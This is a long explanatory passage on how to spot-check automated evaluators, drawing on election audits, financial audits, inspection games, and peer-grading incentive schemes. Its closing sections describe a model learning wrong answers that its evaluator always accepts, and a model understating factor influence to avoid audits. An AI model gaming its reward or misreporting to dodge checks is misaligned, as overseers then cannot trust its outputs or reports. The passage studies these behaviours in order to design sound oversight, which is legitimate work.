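Election officials use the same mathematics to check machine counts. The reported outcome corresponds to an accepted output, and the paper ballots are the trusted reference. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit confirms a wrong outcome.

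Suppose machines report that a candidate won 56% of the votes in a two-candidate race. The audit tests whether the candidate really received half or less. For each sampled ballot, officials multiply the capital by 1.12 if it is a vote for the reported winner and by 0.88 if it is not. With a risk limit of 5%, they stop when the capital reaches 20. This method is called BRAVO. According to *ALPHA* (2022), it is the most widely tried method and comes from a sequential test by the statistician Abraham Wald. If the reported result is right, the audit takes about 420 ballots on average, however many people voted. If the winner had 50.5%, it would take about 60,000.

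Comparing each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it is much faster than only tallying the sampled votes. For a race with 64,000 ballots, a margin of 8% and a risk limit of 10%, officials would need about 80 ballots on average instead of 700. If the machines kept totals only for batches of 500, officials would have to count about 13,000 ballots.

*New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes the newer ALPHA test, which draws ballots without replacement. After each draw, the test recalculates the average that the remaining ballots would have if the candidate had only tied. It also updates an estimate for those ballots, which affects how long the audit takes but not the risk. The tax company can do the same recalculation. If 5% of its 6,000 answers were bad and the lawyer had read 100 without finding one, all 300 bad answers would be among the remaining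 5,900, so the next multiplier would use 0.0508 instead of 0.05.

Colorado held its first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017. In 2022 its risk limit was about 3%, and several counties needed a second round after finding discrepancies in local races, according to CPR News' *Colorado’s ballot counting machines tallied votes securely and accurately, post-election audit finds* (2022). Auditors' mistakes usually caused such discrepancies, and no audit had yet led to a full recount. In the state's 2026 primary, Boulder County checked 289 of about 100,000 ballots and found no discrepancies (Boulder County, *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit*, 2026).

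Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, checking a US Senate race that the winner led by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million. Officials chose the ballots by rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream (Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026)). This meant nobody could know in advance which ballots they would check. Pennsylvania also used dice that month to pick batches of ballots from the governor's race for a hand count (Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026)).

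These audits confirm who won but don't show that the machines counted accurately. A machine that misread one ballot in a hundred could still report the right winner of a lopsided race. The audits also depend on officials being able to count every ballot if the sample isn't convincing. The tax company can't have the lawyer read all 6,000 answers, so it has to decide beforehand what to do if her time runs out before the sample is convincing, such as withholding the list.

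### Sequential audits of accounts

Financial auditors usually want to know how large the errors are, not just whether they change an outcome. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that financial and election audits share a statistical difficulty, because most errors are zero or small but a few can be very large. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapt the election method to accounts in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. Their auditor examines one transaction at a time and stops when a confidence sequence for the misstated share of the money has narrowed to a chosen width, such as five percentage points.

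The auditor can change each transaction's chance of selection after every check, and divides each error found by that chance to estimate the total error. Ideally, the chance would be proportional to the size of the error. Suppose two invoices are misstated, by $300 and $100. If the first has a 75% chance of selection and the second 25%, checking either one gives the correct total of $400, since $300/0.75 and $100/0.25 both equal $400. The auditor doesn't know the errors in advance, so Shekhar and colleagues set each chance in proportion to the recorded amount multiplied by an AI system's estimate of the fraction that is wrong. In their simulations, this took fewer checks than sampling by amount alone when the estimates were within 10% of the truth.

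If the AI's estimates may be far off, a badly wrong invoice could have a tiny chance of selection. The auditor would then have to bet very cautiously, which makes the intervals wide. For this case, Shekhar and colleagues sample by amount and use the AI's estimates only to adjust the results. They learn the size of the adjustment from earlier checks, so it shrinks towards zero if the estimates prove useless. The auditor can also use simple arithmetic to limit the possible share of errors. If the auditor has examined 97% of the money and found errors worth 1% of the total, the true share is between 1% and 4%.

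### Checking a stream of decisions

Many evaluators never finish a list because new outputs keep arriving. Factories have the same problem on a production line. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed a plan that adjusts how much is inspected based on recent results. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row have no defects. They then check only a random fraction, and return to checking everything as soon as they find a defect.

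Suppose the lawyer reads every accepted answer until 30 in a row are good, then reads a random 1 in 20 until she finds a bad answer. She corrects every error she finds. The table shows the long-run averages, assuming errors occur independently and at a constant rate.

| Bad among accepted answers | Share the lawyer reads | Share of answers sent out that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 12% | 2.7% |
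| 5% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 55% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 98% | 0.5% |

The average share of bad answers sent out stays below 5% for any constant evaluator error rate. It is highest, at about 4.9%, when roughly 8% of accepted answers are bad. But the lawyer's workload grows as the evaluator gets worse, and if she can't keep up, the company has to hold answers back. The 5% limit also applies only to the average. If the evaluator suddenly gets worse while she is reading one answer in 20, many bad answers may reach customers before she finds the first.

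A control chart requires a steadier amount of work. The company checks a random sample of the same size each week and plots the number of bad answers. With 100 checks a week and 10% of answers usually bad, the standard deviation is three answers, and the traditional alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 19. If the share of bad answers stays at 10%, the count exceeds 19 by chance about once in 500 weeks. If the share rises to 15%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is still only about 11%, so detecting the change takes about nine weeks on average.

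A cumulative sum chart detects small changes faster. Each week the company adds the number of bad answers minus 12.5 to a running total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises the alarm at 10. If the lawyer finds 15 bad answers every week, the total reaches 10 after four weeks. Without the reset, months of good results would build up a large negative total that could hide a later problem. A capital test for a rising error rate has the same weakness, since its capital shrinks almost to nothing while the evaluator is doing well. Zhou and colleagues mention e-detectors, which adapt e-processes to look for a change that could begin at any time.

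### When to start a new sample

The company needs to restart its test with a capital of 1, without waiting for an alarm, when it knows that something has changed, such as the evaluator's version, prompt or threshold, the model writing the answers, the group of customers or the tax year. After such a change, the lawyer's earlier grades apply to a different set of answers.

Some changes, such as outputs getting longer, are less obvious. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents that browse the web, in which three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since longer runs can differ in other ways. Still, a company that notices its outputs getting longer has good reason to draw a new sample. It can monitor length, topic, evaluator scores and pass rate across all outputs without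 using the lawyer's time, although the errors can change even if the pass rate stays steady.

Each restart also adds to the risk of passing a bad evaluator. If the company releases a new evaluator every month and tests each one at a 5% risk, it could have a 46% chance of wrongly passing at least one in a year when all twelve are bad. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, it could require a capital of 240 instead of 20 for each test.

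### Anytime-valid checks of language-model judges

Several methods published in 2026 combine continuous checking with a judge's verdicts. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language-model judges score each output in a stream, and a random draw then decides whether a person labels it. Each output is equally likely to be checked until people have labeled about 30. After that, the method uses past labels to predict the human label for each new output and checks more often where the prediction is less certain, while keeping a minimum chance of selection for every output.

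The method corrects these predictions as active statistical inference does, so its estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. Gao and colleagues then bet against each possible value of the overall average, much as in the capital test above.

They tested the method with three kinds of faulty judge, using simulated streams of 10,000 outputs:

- Biased judges gave scores that were much too high. The shift would turn a score of 50% into about 82%.
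- Correlated judges shared most of their random error, with a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.16.
- Jointly failing judges all misread the same 8% or so of outputs in the same direction.

In every case the intervals remained valid at the 95% level, and the method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. A method that uses no human labels can give inaccurate estimates when its judges tend to make mistakes together. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, an estimate based only on three judges had a typical error of 0.9 percentage points when their mistakes were independent and 3.4 points when they were strongly related. When humans checked a random 10% of the outputs, the error never exceeded 1 point.

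The savings in labels were moderate. Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative, to estimate how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people's preferences on Chatbot Arena to within an interval ten points wide. Their tests also suggest caution about using judges' uncertainty or disagreement to choose what to check. Checking more often where the judges were uncertain worked about as well as checking at random, and checking where they disagreed was markedly worse. Using past labels to learn where people's verdicts were hard to predict did help.

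Continuous monitoring produced wider intervals. At the end of a simulated stream with about 2,000 labels, the confidence sequence was 5.4 points wide on average, compared with 3.4 points for an interval calculated only once. The guarantee also assumes that the outputs keep coming from the same source and that the human labels are correct. Ameur and colleagues likewise restrict their version to an unchanging agent working on independently drawn tasks.

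Those methods estimate an overall average, but a tester may want to look for weak spots. Zhou and colleagues let the tester choose a different group of inputs before every check, by any method, and draw one input at random from that group. Suppose the hypothesis is that no sizeable group has more than 10% bad answers, and the tester suspects that some have 30%. Each bad answer then multiplies the capital by 3 and each good one by about 0.78, so four bad answers in nine checks are enough to reject the hypothesis. Rejecting it shows that at least one group is worse than the limit, but not how common bad answers are overall. If the tester finds nothing, the model may still have weak spots in groups the tester didn't check.

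*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines when human checks can be phased out in comparisons between pairs of models. Human sampling can shrink to nothing if the judge always predicts the human verdict exactly. Otherwise, the paper proves that if the chance of asking people about a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of how often one model wins can keep improving at the usual rate, in which four times as much data halves the error. Slower improvement may still be possible. The paper's method can reduce how often people compare expensive models, and it cut costs by up to 53% in simulations, but it keeps a minimum chance of selecting every pair.

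If the tax company halves its checks every month, from 300 to 150 to 75 and so on, it will never make more than 600 in total. The margin of error on a 10% false acceptance share will therefore never fall below 2.4 percentage points, however many answers the evaluator judges. A small but steady number of checks avoids this and also helps detect changes in the evaluator's accuracy. If bad answers suddenly rose from almost none to 20% of those the evaluator accepted, ten random checks a week would have an 89% chance of finding at least one in the first week.

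## When being checked changes behaviour

The calculations so far assume that error rates stay the same whether or not anyone is checking. But people who grade for marks or money may work carefully if they are likely to be penalised for carelessness, and guess if they aren't. A checking rule then has to measure errors and also make careful work worth the effort. The theory is clearest for peer grading, in which students grade each other's assignments and a teaching assistant regrades some of them.

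### How often to check a student grader

Suppose 80% of assignments are good and the rest are poor. A student who reads an assignment carefully judges it correctly 90% of the time. The assistant is equally accurate, and their errors are independent. Careful reading takes effort equivalent to one point (c = 1), and matching the assistant's grade earns the student 25 points (R = 25).

| Student's strategy | Chance of matching the assistant |
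|---|---|
| Read carefully and report honestly | 82% |
| Always report "good" | 74% |
| Always report "poor" | 26% |

Guessing "good" does well because the assistant calls 74% of assignments good (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Two careful readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, work out how often the assistant has to check. In their simplest scheme, the assistant checks each grade with a fixed probability p, and an unchecked student receives a constant reward. The constant doesn't affect the student's choice, because honest and lazy students receive it equally often. Honest reading is worthwhile once its extra expected reward covers the effort. If h is an honest student's chance of matching the assistant and g is the best guesser's, the minimum is

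p = c / (R(h − g))

In this example, the required checking rate is 1 / (25 × 0.08), so the assistant has to check half of all grades. If only half of the assignments were good, guessing would match 50% of the time and checking one grade in eight would be enough. If careful reading meant giving up more than two points, it would not be worthwhile even if the assistant checked every grade.

If the assistant rewards unchecked students for agreeing with a classmate, they can all earn the reward by reporting "good" without reading anything. In this example, the assistant would have to check about 85% of grades before students earned more by all reading honestly than by all reporting "good". Gao and colleagues prove that adding agreement rewards never reduces the checking needed under any general-purpose scheme they knew of. The proof assumes that students can coordinate on something easy to see,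 such as an essay's length.

*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes a working peer-grading system that leaves agreement rewards off by default for this reason. The researchers had seen students in their own classes give high grades to avoid the work of grading. Appeals don't prevent this because few students appeal against a high grade. By default, the system randomly selects assignments to check. New graders start in a supervised group, where an assistant regrades everything, and leave it once they have earned at least 35 of the 50 points available for their five latest reviews.

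### Checking one grade more than another

A fixed rate checks more than necessary, because it makes guessing "poor" far less rewarding than guessing "good", when both only need to be no better than honest reading. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, let the chance of a check depend on the reported grade. In their model, students earn points only when the assistant checks them. The lowest rates that make honest reading the best choice, whatever other students do, are

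rate for "good" = (c/R) × P(poor) / D

rate for "poor" = (c/R) × P(good) / D

P(good) and P(poor) are the chances that a careful reader reports each grade. In this example, they are 0.74 and 0.26. D is the chance that two careful readers both report "good", times the chance that both report "poor", minus the square of the chance that the first reports "good" and the second "poor". Here, D is 0.65 × 0.17 − 0.09², or 0.1024. The assistant therefore checks about 10% of "good" grades and 29% of "poor" ones.

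| Student's strategy | Average points, 50% of all grades checked | Average points, 10% of "good" and 29% of "poor" checked |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully, after the cost of effort | 9.25 | 1.88 |
| Always report "good" | 9.25 | 1.88 |
| Always report "poor" | 3.25 | 1.88 |

At these minimum rates, a student does equally well by reading or guessing, and slightly higher rates make honest reading strictly better. When three students grade each assignment, the assistant has to grade 18% of assignments instead of 50%. With ten students, the assistant has to grade just under a quarter, because a single "poor" report is enough to raise the chance of a check to 29%.

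The rarer grade gets more checks because a student can earn points only by being checked. A lazy student would guess the common grade, so guessing is less rewarding when that grade is rarely checked. If unchecked students instead received the full 25 points and checked students lost them for a mismatch, the two rates would swap, to 29% for "good" and 10% for "poor". A check could then only take points away, so the assistant would have to focus checks on the grade a lazy student would choose.

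The best rule sometimes ignores an assistant's grade that is already available. Suppose two students report "good" and one reports "poor". The "poor" report gives the assistant a 29% chance of grading the assignment, but the rule uses that grade to check each "good" report only about a third of the time. If the rule used it for all three students, a student who always guessed "good" would earn points whenever a classmate's "poor" report led the assistant to grade the assignment. To keep honest "poor" reports worthwhile, the chance of a check would have to be 29% with one such report, 39% with two and 44% with three. The assistant would then have to grade 21% of assignments instead of 18%.

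The proof applies only when there are two possible grades. It also requires the instructor to know how common good assignments are, how accurate careful readers are and how the reward compares with the effort. When a careful reader is equally likely to report either grade, the two rates are the same and the rule saves nothing.

The rule can fail if the instructor wrongly assumes that 80% of assignments are good. If 90% are good, the checking rates calculated for 80% give a student about 2.1 points for always guessing "good" and 1.5 for honest reading. Checking every grade at the same fixed rate would not work either, because always guessing "good" would match the assistant as often as honest reading does. Rates that depend on the grade could still work, but the instructor would have to know that 90% of assignments are good and check 12.5% of "good" grades and 57% of "poor" ones.

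### Auditing claims that benefit the person making them

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a similar problem in lending, where the borrower knows how much a project earned and the lender can find out only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the repayment can't depend on reported earnings, because the borrower would always report whichever figure led to the smallest payment. Townsend shows that if each report either always or never leads to an audit, then under fairly general conditions the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower repays a fixed amount and is audited only after reporting earnings too low to cover it. Higher reports need no audit, because the borrower gains nothing by overstating earnings.

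Townsend then shows that random audits can be cheaper. Suppose a business earns $120,000 in a good year and owes the lender $80,000, and earns $40,000 in a bad year and owes $30,000. After a good year, an honest owner keeps $40,000. An owner who falsely claims a bad year keeps $90,000 if not audited and nothing if audited. Lying therefore pays less than honesty on average if the lender audits more than five-ninths (about 56%) of bad-year reports. Fewer audits would deter an owner who dislikes risk. With a severe enough penalty, the necessary share could be close to zero, although real penalties have limits.

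The lender's rule resembles the version of peer grading in which unchecked students receive full points. In both, an audit can only hurt the person audited, so the auditor should check the claim that a dishonest or lazy person would make.

### Why the checks should be unpredictable

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s.

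Suppose a contractor writes two batches of tax answers and the lawyer has time to check only one. If the contractor does a batch carelessly, he gains one unit if the lawyer doesn't check it and loses one unit if she does. Before starting the second batch, he finds out whether she checked the first.

The contractor can be careless with the first batch, or wait and be careless with the second only if the lawyer has already used her check.

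| Chance that the lawyer checks the first batch | Average gain from carelessness in the first batch | Average gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 33.3% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 |

If the lawyer always checks the same batch, the contractor can be careless with the other one at no risk. Choosing the batch by coin toss cuts the contractor's average gain from one unit to half a unit, which the contractor gets by waiting to see whether the first batch is checked and being careless with the second only if it is. The lawyer does best by checking the first batch one time in three, which limits the contractor's average gain to a third of a unit.

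*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the solution for any number of periods and inspections. With ten batches and two checks, for example, the lawyer should check the first batch with a probability of about 18%, slightly less than the 20% an even spread would give. The best probability doesn't depend on how many careless batches have already got through, which is useful because the lawyer usually doesn't know that number.

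In this game the contractor gains only because the lawyer can use up her single check before the second batch. If she chooses which batch to check by coin toss and doesn't reveal the choice until both are finished, the contractor's average gain falls to zero. She can also toss a separate coin for each batch, so that the second is never safe from a check, but she will sometimes have to check both.

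The lawyer can safely publish the chance of a check as long as she keeps the individual selections secret. Publishing it can even help. In von Stengel's version, where the inspector publicly commits to the random schedule, the other side obeys the rules until no inspections remain.

### What carries over to AI

These results apply directly to people and companies in AI, such as contractors who grade outputs or a company that sells access to a language model and could save money by secretly using a cheaper one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes checking a random sample of such a company's responses. If the company cheats on a tenth of requests and each check of a dishonest response has a 1% chance of exposing it, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the company at least once, however many requests it handles. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes similar spot checks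 of AI training, adds that the deterrent is stronger than the chance of detection in one round suggests.

An evaluator model may respond to a checking rule if someone explains the rule to it or trains it on the resulting scores, even though it earns no wage and doesn't choose whether to make an effort as a student does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to estimate how strongly each part of a question had influenced their answers. An auditor can test an estimate by changing that part of the question several times and counting how often the answer changes. The model loses points for any difference between its estimate and the result.

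If the auditor tests mostly the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid tests by reporting that nothing mattered. Even honest claims lose points on average, because a few tests give only a rough estimate of the true influence. In a simulation, a program that maximised its expected score reported no influence for 36.9% of the parts that had some. When the auditor chose what to test without regard to the program's claims, the program reported everything truthfully. Choosing just 10% of the tests this way brought truthful reporting back to about 98%.

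Five real language models mostly made the same choices when Zhang and colleagues showed them a table of expected scores, but much less often when they had only a description of the rule. So these models could follow an incentive when shown it, but didn't reliably work it out from the rule.

Zarkoob and colleagues' best rule also depends on what the grader reports, but their result doesn't contradict this one because they set the rates by calculating how a self-interested student would respond. The auditor in the simulation only followed the model's claims. For the tax company, the danger is a rule that sends the lawyer only answers with low evaluator scores, because a contractor who knew the rule could avoid her by learning what earns a high score. Giving every answer a minimum chance of selection, used earlier to keep estimates stable, also prevents this.

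Training creates an incentive even if nobody tells the model about the checks. As an earlier section explained, training on an evaluator's verdicts rewards whatever the evaluator accepts and can raise the rate of false acceptances. Suppose the company's model earns a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and learns to produce a kind of wrong answer that the evaluator always accepts. Ordinary attempts earn less, 0.6 on average. If the lawyer reduces the reward to zero whenever she finds a bad answer, she has to check about 43% of accepted answers for ordinary attempts to earn as much as the trick. If she can check only 5%, she has to set the reward for each bad answer she finds to about −7.5.

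Such rare, large penalties also make training erratic. A student can respond to an announced risk before anyone is caught, but a model in training learns from the rewards it receives. If it uses the trick in 20 answers and the lawyer checks 5% of answers, there is a 36% chance that she checks none of the 20 and they all earn the full reward.

### Keeping fresh checks out of training

A company can also use the lawyer's grades to retrain the evaluator, which takes far less of her time than correcting rewards during training. But once the company does this, those grades no longer measure how well the evaluator works.

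Suppose the lawyer has found 30 bad answers among 300 accepted ones. The retrained evaluator still accepts every good answer and rejects all 30 bad ones, but it catches only half of the 570 bad answers she hasn't read. On the old sample, it accepts 270 answers, all good, which would suggest a false acceptance share below 1.1%. Among the answers she hasn't read, however, it accepts 5,415, of which 285, or 5.3%, are bad. The original 10% estimate is also out of date, so the company needs a new random sample of the answers that the retrained evaluator accepts.

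The lawyer should also check some newly rejected answers. Examples of bad answers that were accepted may teach the evaluator to be stricter in general and reject more good answers too.

The company can keep measuring the evaluator while improving it by dividing the lawyer's checks before she starts. Of every 300, it might draw 200 at random for measurement and choose the other 100 for training, perhaps from the answers most likely to be wrong. With a false acceptance share near 5%, 200 random checks give a margin of error of about three percentage points. Answers to near-identical questions should stay in the same group, since an evaluator trained on one would probably recognise the other.

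Once the company has recorded its estimate, it can also use the 200 grades for training, as long as it draws a new sample for the next estimate. It also needs a new sample if it used the old one to choose between versions of the evaluator, for the same reason as when it chooses a threshold. For example, it might test ten versions on 200 answers each, when every version's actual false acceptance share is 5.3%. If the results varied independently, the best version would typically appear to have a share of about 3%.

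## When the trusted reference is wrong

So far, "good" and "bad" have meant whatever the lawyer says. But she makes mistakes too, and they matter most when few of the accepted answers are bad.

Suppose 2% of accepted answers are bad, and the lawyer misses a fifth of the bad ones and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones. She would flag 1.6% of all accepted answers correctly and 2.9% by mistake. The company would measure a false acceptance share of 4.5%, more than twice the true figure, and nearly two-thirds of her flags would be wrong. The table shows the effect of the same error rates on other lists.

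| True share of bad answers | Share the lawyer flags | Flags that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 88% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 25% |
| 30% | 26.1% | 8% |

When 10% of the accepted answers are bad, her two kinds of error nearly cancel, and above about 13% she flags too few. An evaluator that never accepted a bad answer would pass 59 checks without a flag only 17% of the time.

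### Correcting for the reviewer's errors

If the company knows how often the lawyer errs, it can correct the share she flags with the Rogan–Gladen formula, as Choi and colleagues do for imperfect human graders. If she flags a share d of the bad answers and a share e of the good ones, then

true share = (flagged share − e) / (d − e)

Here that is (4.54% − 3%) / 0.77, or 2%.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. With 300 checks by this lawyer, the margin of error on the 2% estimate is about 3.1 points, compared with 1.6 if she never erred. About 7% of the time, she would flag fewer than nine answers, and the corrected share would be negative.

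The company also has to measure d and e, using answers whose quality has been established by a more careful process. If it has 200 such good answers and 50 bad ones, the margin grows to about 4.3 points. Even if the lawyer then read all 6,000 accepted answers, the margin would still be about 3 points, because reading more answers doesn't improve the estimates of her error rates. Without answers of known quality, and with only one verdict per answer, the company can't separate her errors from the evaluator's.

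The formula also fails if the lawyer and the evaluator tend to miss the same mistakes. In the original example, the evaluator accepts 600 of 4,000 bad answers. Suppose the lawyer would miss 800 of the 4,000, or 20%, but 300 of those are among the 600 that the evaluator accepted, because both miss subtle mistakes. She then flags 300 bad answers and 162 good ones, which is 7.7% of the accepted list. Correcting this with her overall miss rate of 20% gives 6.1%, even further from the true 10%. The company should therefore measure her error rates on answers that the evaluator accepted.

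### Hiding the evaluator's verdict

A reviewer who sees a machine's verdict first may go along with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 paid online workers. In the main task, the workers tagged 200 quotes from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19 with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4.

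Majorities of unaided workers chose 40% of GPT-4's tags. Majorities of workers who had seen its suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, even when the suggestions were labelled as coming from an AI. Evaluating GPT-4 against the tags from workers who had seen its suggestions would have been badly misleading. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missing and unwarranted tags, was 0.79 against those tags and 0.47 against the unaided workers' tags. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made workers more confident.

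The themes were open to interpretation and the workers weren't specialists, so a specialist such as a tax lawyer may be harder to sway. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers seven studies in which experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Four found no over-reliance on automated advice, and the other three found much weaker evidence of it than studies of non-experts did.

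Anchoring can also affect tasks with one right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to flag it. The tax company should therefore make passing an answer as much work as failing it, for instance by asking the lawyer for a reason either way.

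AI reviewers need the same protection. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence.

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) reports a blinded audit of the automated labels in a benchmark that tests how accurately language models assess their own limits. Wang graded 420 items without seeing the automated scores, and the two sets of labels agreed on about 90% of items. Wang attributes 40 of the 42 disagreements to software that misread a model's response, one to an ambiguous item and one to a genuine labelling error, and so reports a genuine error rate of 0.24%. The 90% agreement rate is more informative than this error rate, because a label is still wrong if the software misread the response, and because Wang sorted the disagreements after the blinded stage.

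Reviewers who can see an evaluator's verdicts can be swayed toward agreeing with them. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a hand check of 272 items against the recorded automated verdicts found 96% agreement, which this anchoring may have inflated. But agreement can also be high when the reviewer is blinded. For *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert graded AI agents' work without seeing the judges' scores and came within one point of them on 98% of the items compared.

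The lawyer can still benefit from the evaluator's reasoning if she records her own verdict first. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for inferring speakers' attributes from text, annotators saw a model's labels only after making their own. The model had sometimes found clues that people had overlooked. An expert then reviewed the disagreements.

### Second reviewers, adjudication and seeded answers

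When a single reviewer disagrees with the evaluator, nobody can tell which is wrong. For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person sorted 105 model responses into the same categories as an automated judge. The judge agreed on 35 of the 38 responses that the person labelled "compliance", but on only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help". The judge may have been wrong about the other 22, or the person may have understood the category differently.

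Having a second person label the same outputs independently shows how much disagreement is normal. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people labelled each of 90 model responses and agreed on 88.9% of them, while a language-model judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time. If everyone's mistakes were independent, each person was wrong about 6% of the time and the judge about 8%. Treating one person's labels as the truth would have put the judge's error rate at 13%. If the people and the judge share some mistakes, these error rates are too low.

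Majority voting removes many independent errors. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of bad answers and wrongly flag 3% of good ones. A majority of them misses about 10% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 0.3% of the good ones. On the list with 2% bad answers, the majority would flag 2.05%, almost exactly the true share. The third reviewer only has to read the answers on which the first two disagree, about 19 in a sample of 300.

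Voting helps less when an answer is hard for everyone to judge. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models resist requests that breach research integrity, three people independently labelled nearly 1,000 responses. They agreed with each other least on responses to covert requests, and the language-model judges also agreed least with the people's majority verdict on those responses.

It is cheaper to have a second expert recheck only the answers that the lawyer flagged. In a sample of 300 from the list with 2% bad answers, she flags about 14. An expert who made no mistakes would confirm about five of those, giving a share of 1.6%, which is much closer to the true 2% than her 4.5%. But rechecking only the flags can never raise the share, just as Texas's rescoring can never lower a student's score. If 10% of the answers were bad, rechecking would move the estimate from 10.7% to 8%,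 which is less accurate. To avoid this, the second expert should also read a random sample of the answers that the lawyer passed.

The company can also measure the lawyer's error rates by mixing in answers whose quality it already knows, much as METR included human-written patches that projects had already merged. It should leave these answers out of the count. With fifty known bad answers, it could measure a 20% miss rate to within about 11 points.

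Seeded answers also have to be hard enough. Schroeder and colleagues gave each worker two check questions, chosen because nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on the answers. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks, and the rate didn't change significantly when they saw AI suggestions, although the suggestions strongly affected their other answers. Easy questions can identify inattentive reviewers, but not those who defer to the machine. For the tax company, the best seeds are bad answers that the evaluator once accepted and a panel later rejected.

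### When more than one verdict is defensible

Two competent reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. For example, if the law is unsettled, one lawyer may pass an answer that another would fail, and a form that allows only "good" or "bad" hides this.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are clearly good, 10 are clearly bad and 20 could reasonably go either way. The lawyer has to choose, so she passes all 20.

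| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly good answers accepted | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Clearly bad answers accepted | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Debatable answers accepted | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Agreement with the lawyer's forced choices | 80% | 95% |
| Verdicts that are defensible | 100% | 95% |

Evaluator B agrees with the lawyer more often, but it is the only one that made any indefensible decisions.

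*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) formally separates three reasons why people's ratings vary: genuine differences in interpretation, careless errors, and the way each person chooses when several ratings seem reasonable but the form allows only one. Forced choices alone can't separate these. If half of the reviewers pass an answer, they may firmly disagree with the other half, or all the reviewers may think either verdict is fine. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that looked best under the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

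They recommend asking reviewers for every rating they consider reasonable. For a pass-or-fail check, the company could add a third option, "either", and report a range. If the lawyer finds six clearly bad answers and 12 debatable ones among 300, the false acceptance share in the sample is between 2% and 6%. The company should also keep each reviewer's verdict as well as the majority's, because a 3–2 vote is much weaker evidence than a unanimous one. In Schroeder and colleagues' unaided group, at least three of five people chose 40% of GPT-4's tags, but all five chose only 8%.

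### What each kind of reference certifies

An expert's opinion isn't the only possible reference, and other kinds fail in different ways.

| Reference | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | A qualified person found the output acceptable | The expert's own slips and blind spots |
| Majority vote | Most reviewers reached the same verdict | Mistakes that the reviewers share |
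| Executed tests | The program behaved correctly in the cases tested | Behaviour that nobody tested |
| Later outcomes | What happened in the cases followed up | Lucky results, and cases nobody followed up |
| Formal proof | The statement follows from the stated assumptions | Whether it is the statement that people meant |

Executed tests are repeatable, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. In *CheckerBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs that scan code for a particular security flaw. One test ran each program on the flawed code and the repaired version to see whether it could tell them apart. On average, 73.65% of attempts passed this test, but only 32.30% also met every other requirement, such as capturing the nature of the flaw and raising few false alarms elsewhere. Faulty programs don't account for all of the difference, because some requirements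 concerned how the agent worked, and a language model assessed several of them.

Later outcomes are independent of both the evaluator and the reviewer, but they take time to arrive and are often missing. If the tax authority never questions a customer's return, the company's answer may have been right, or the authority may not have checked it.

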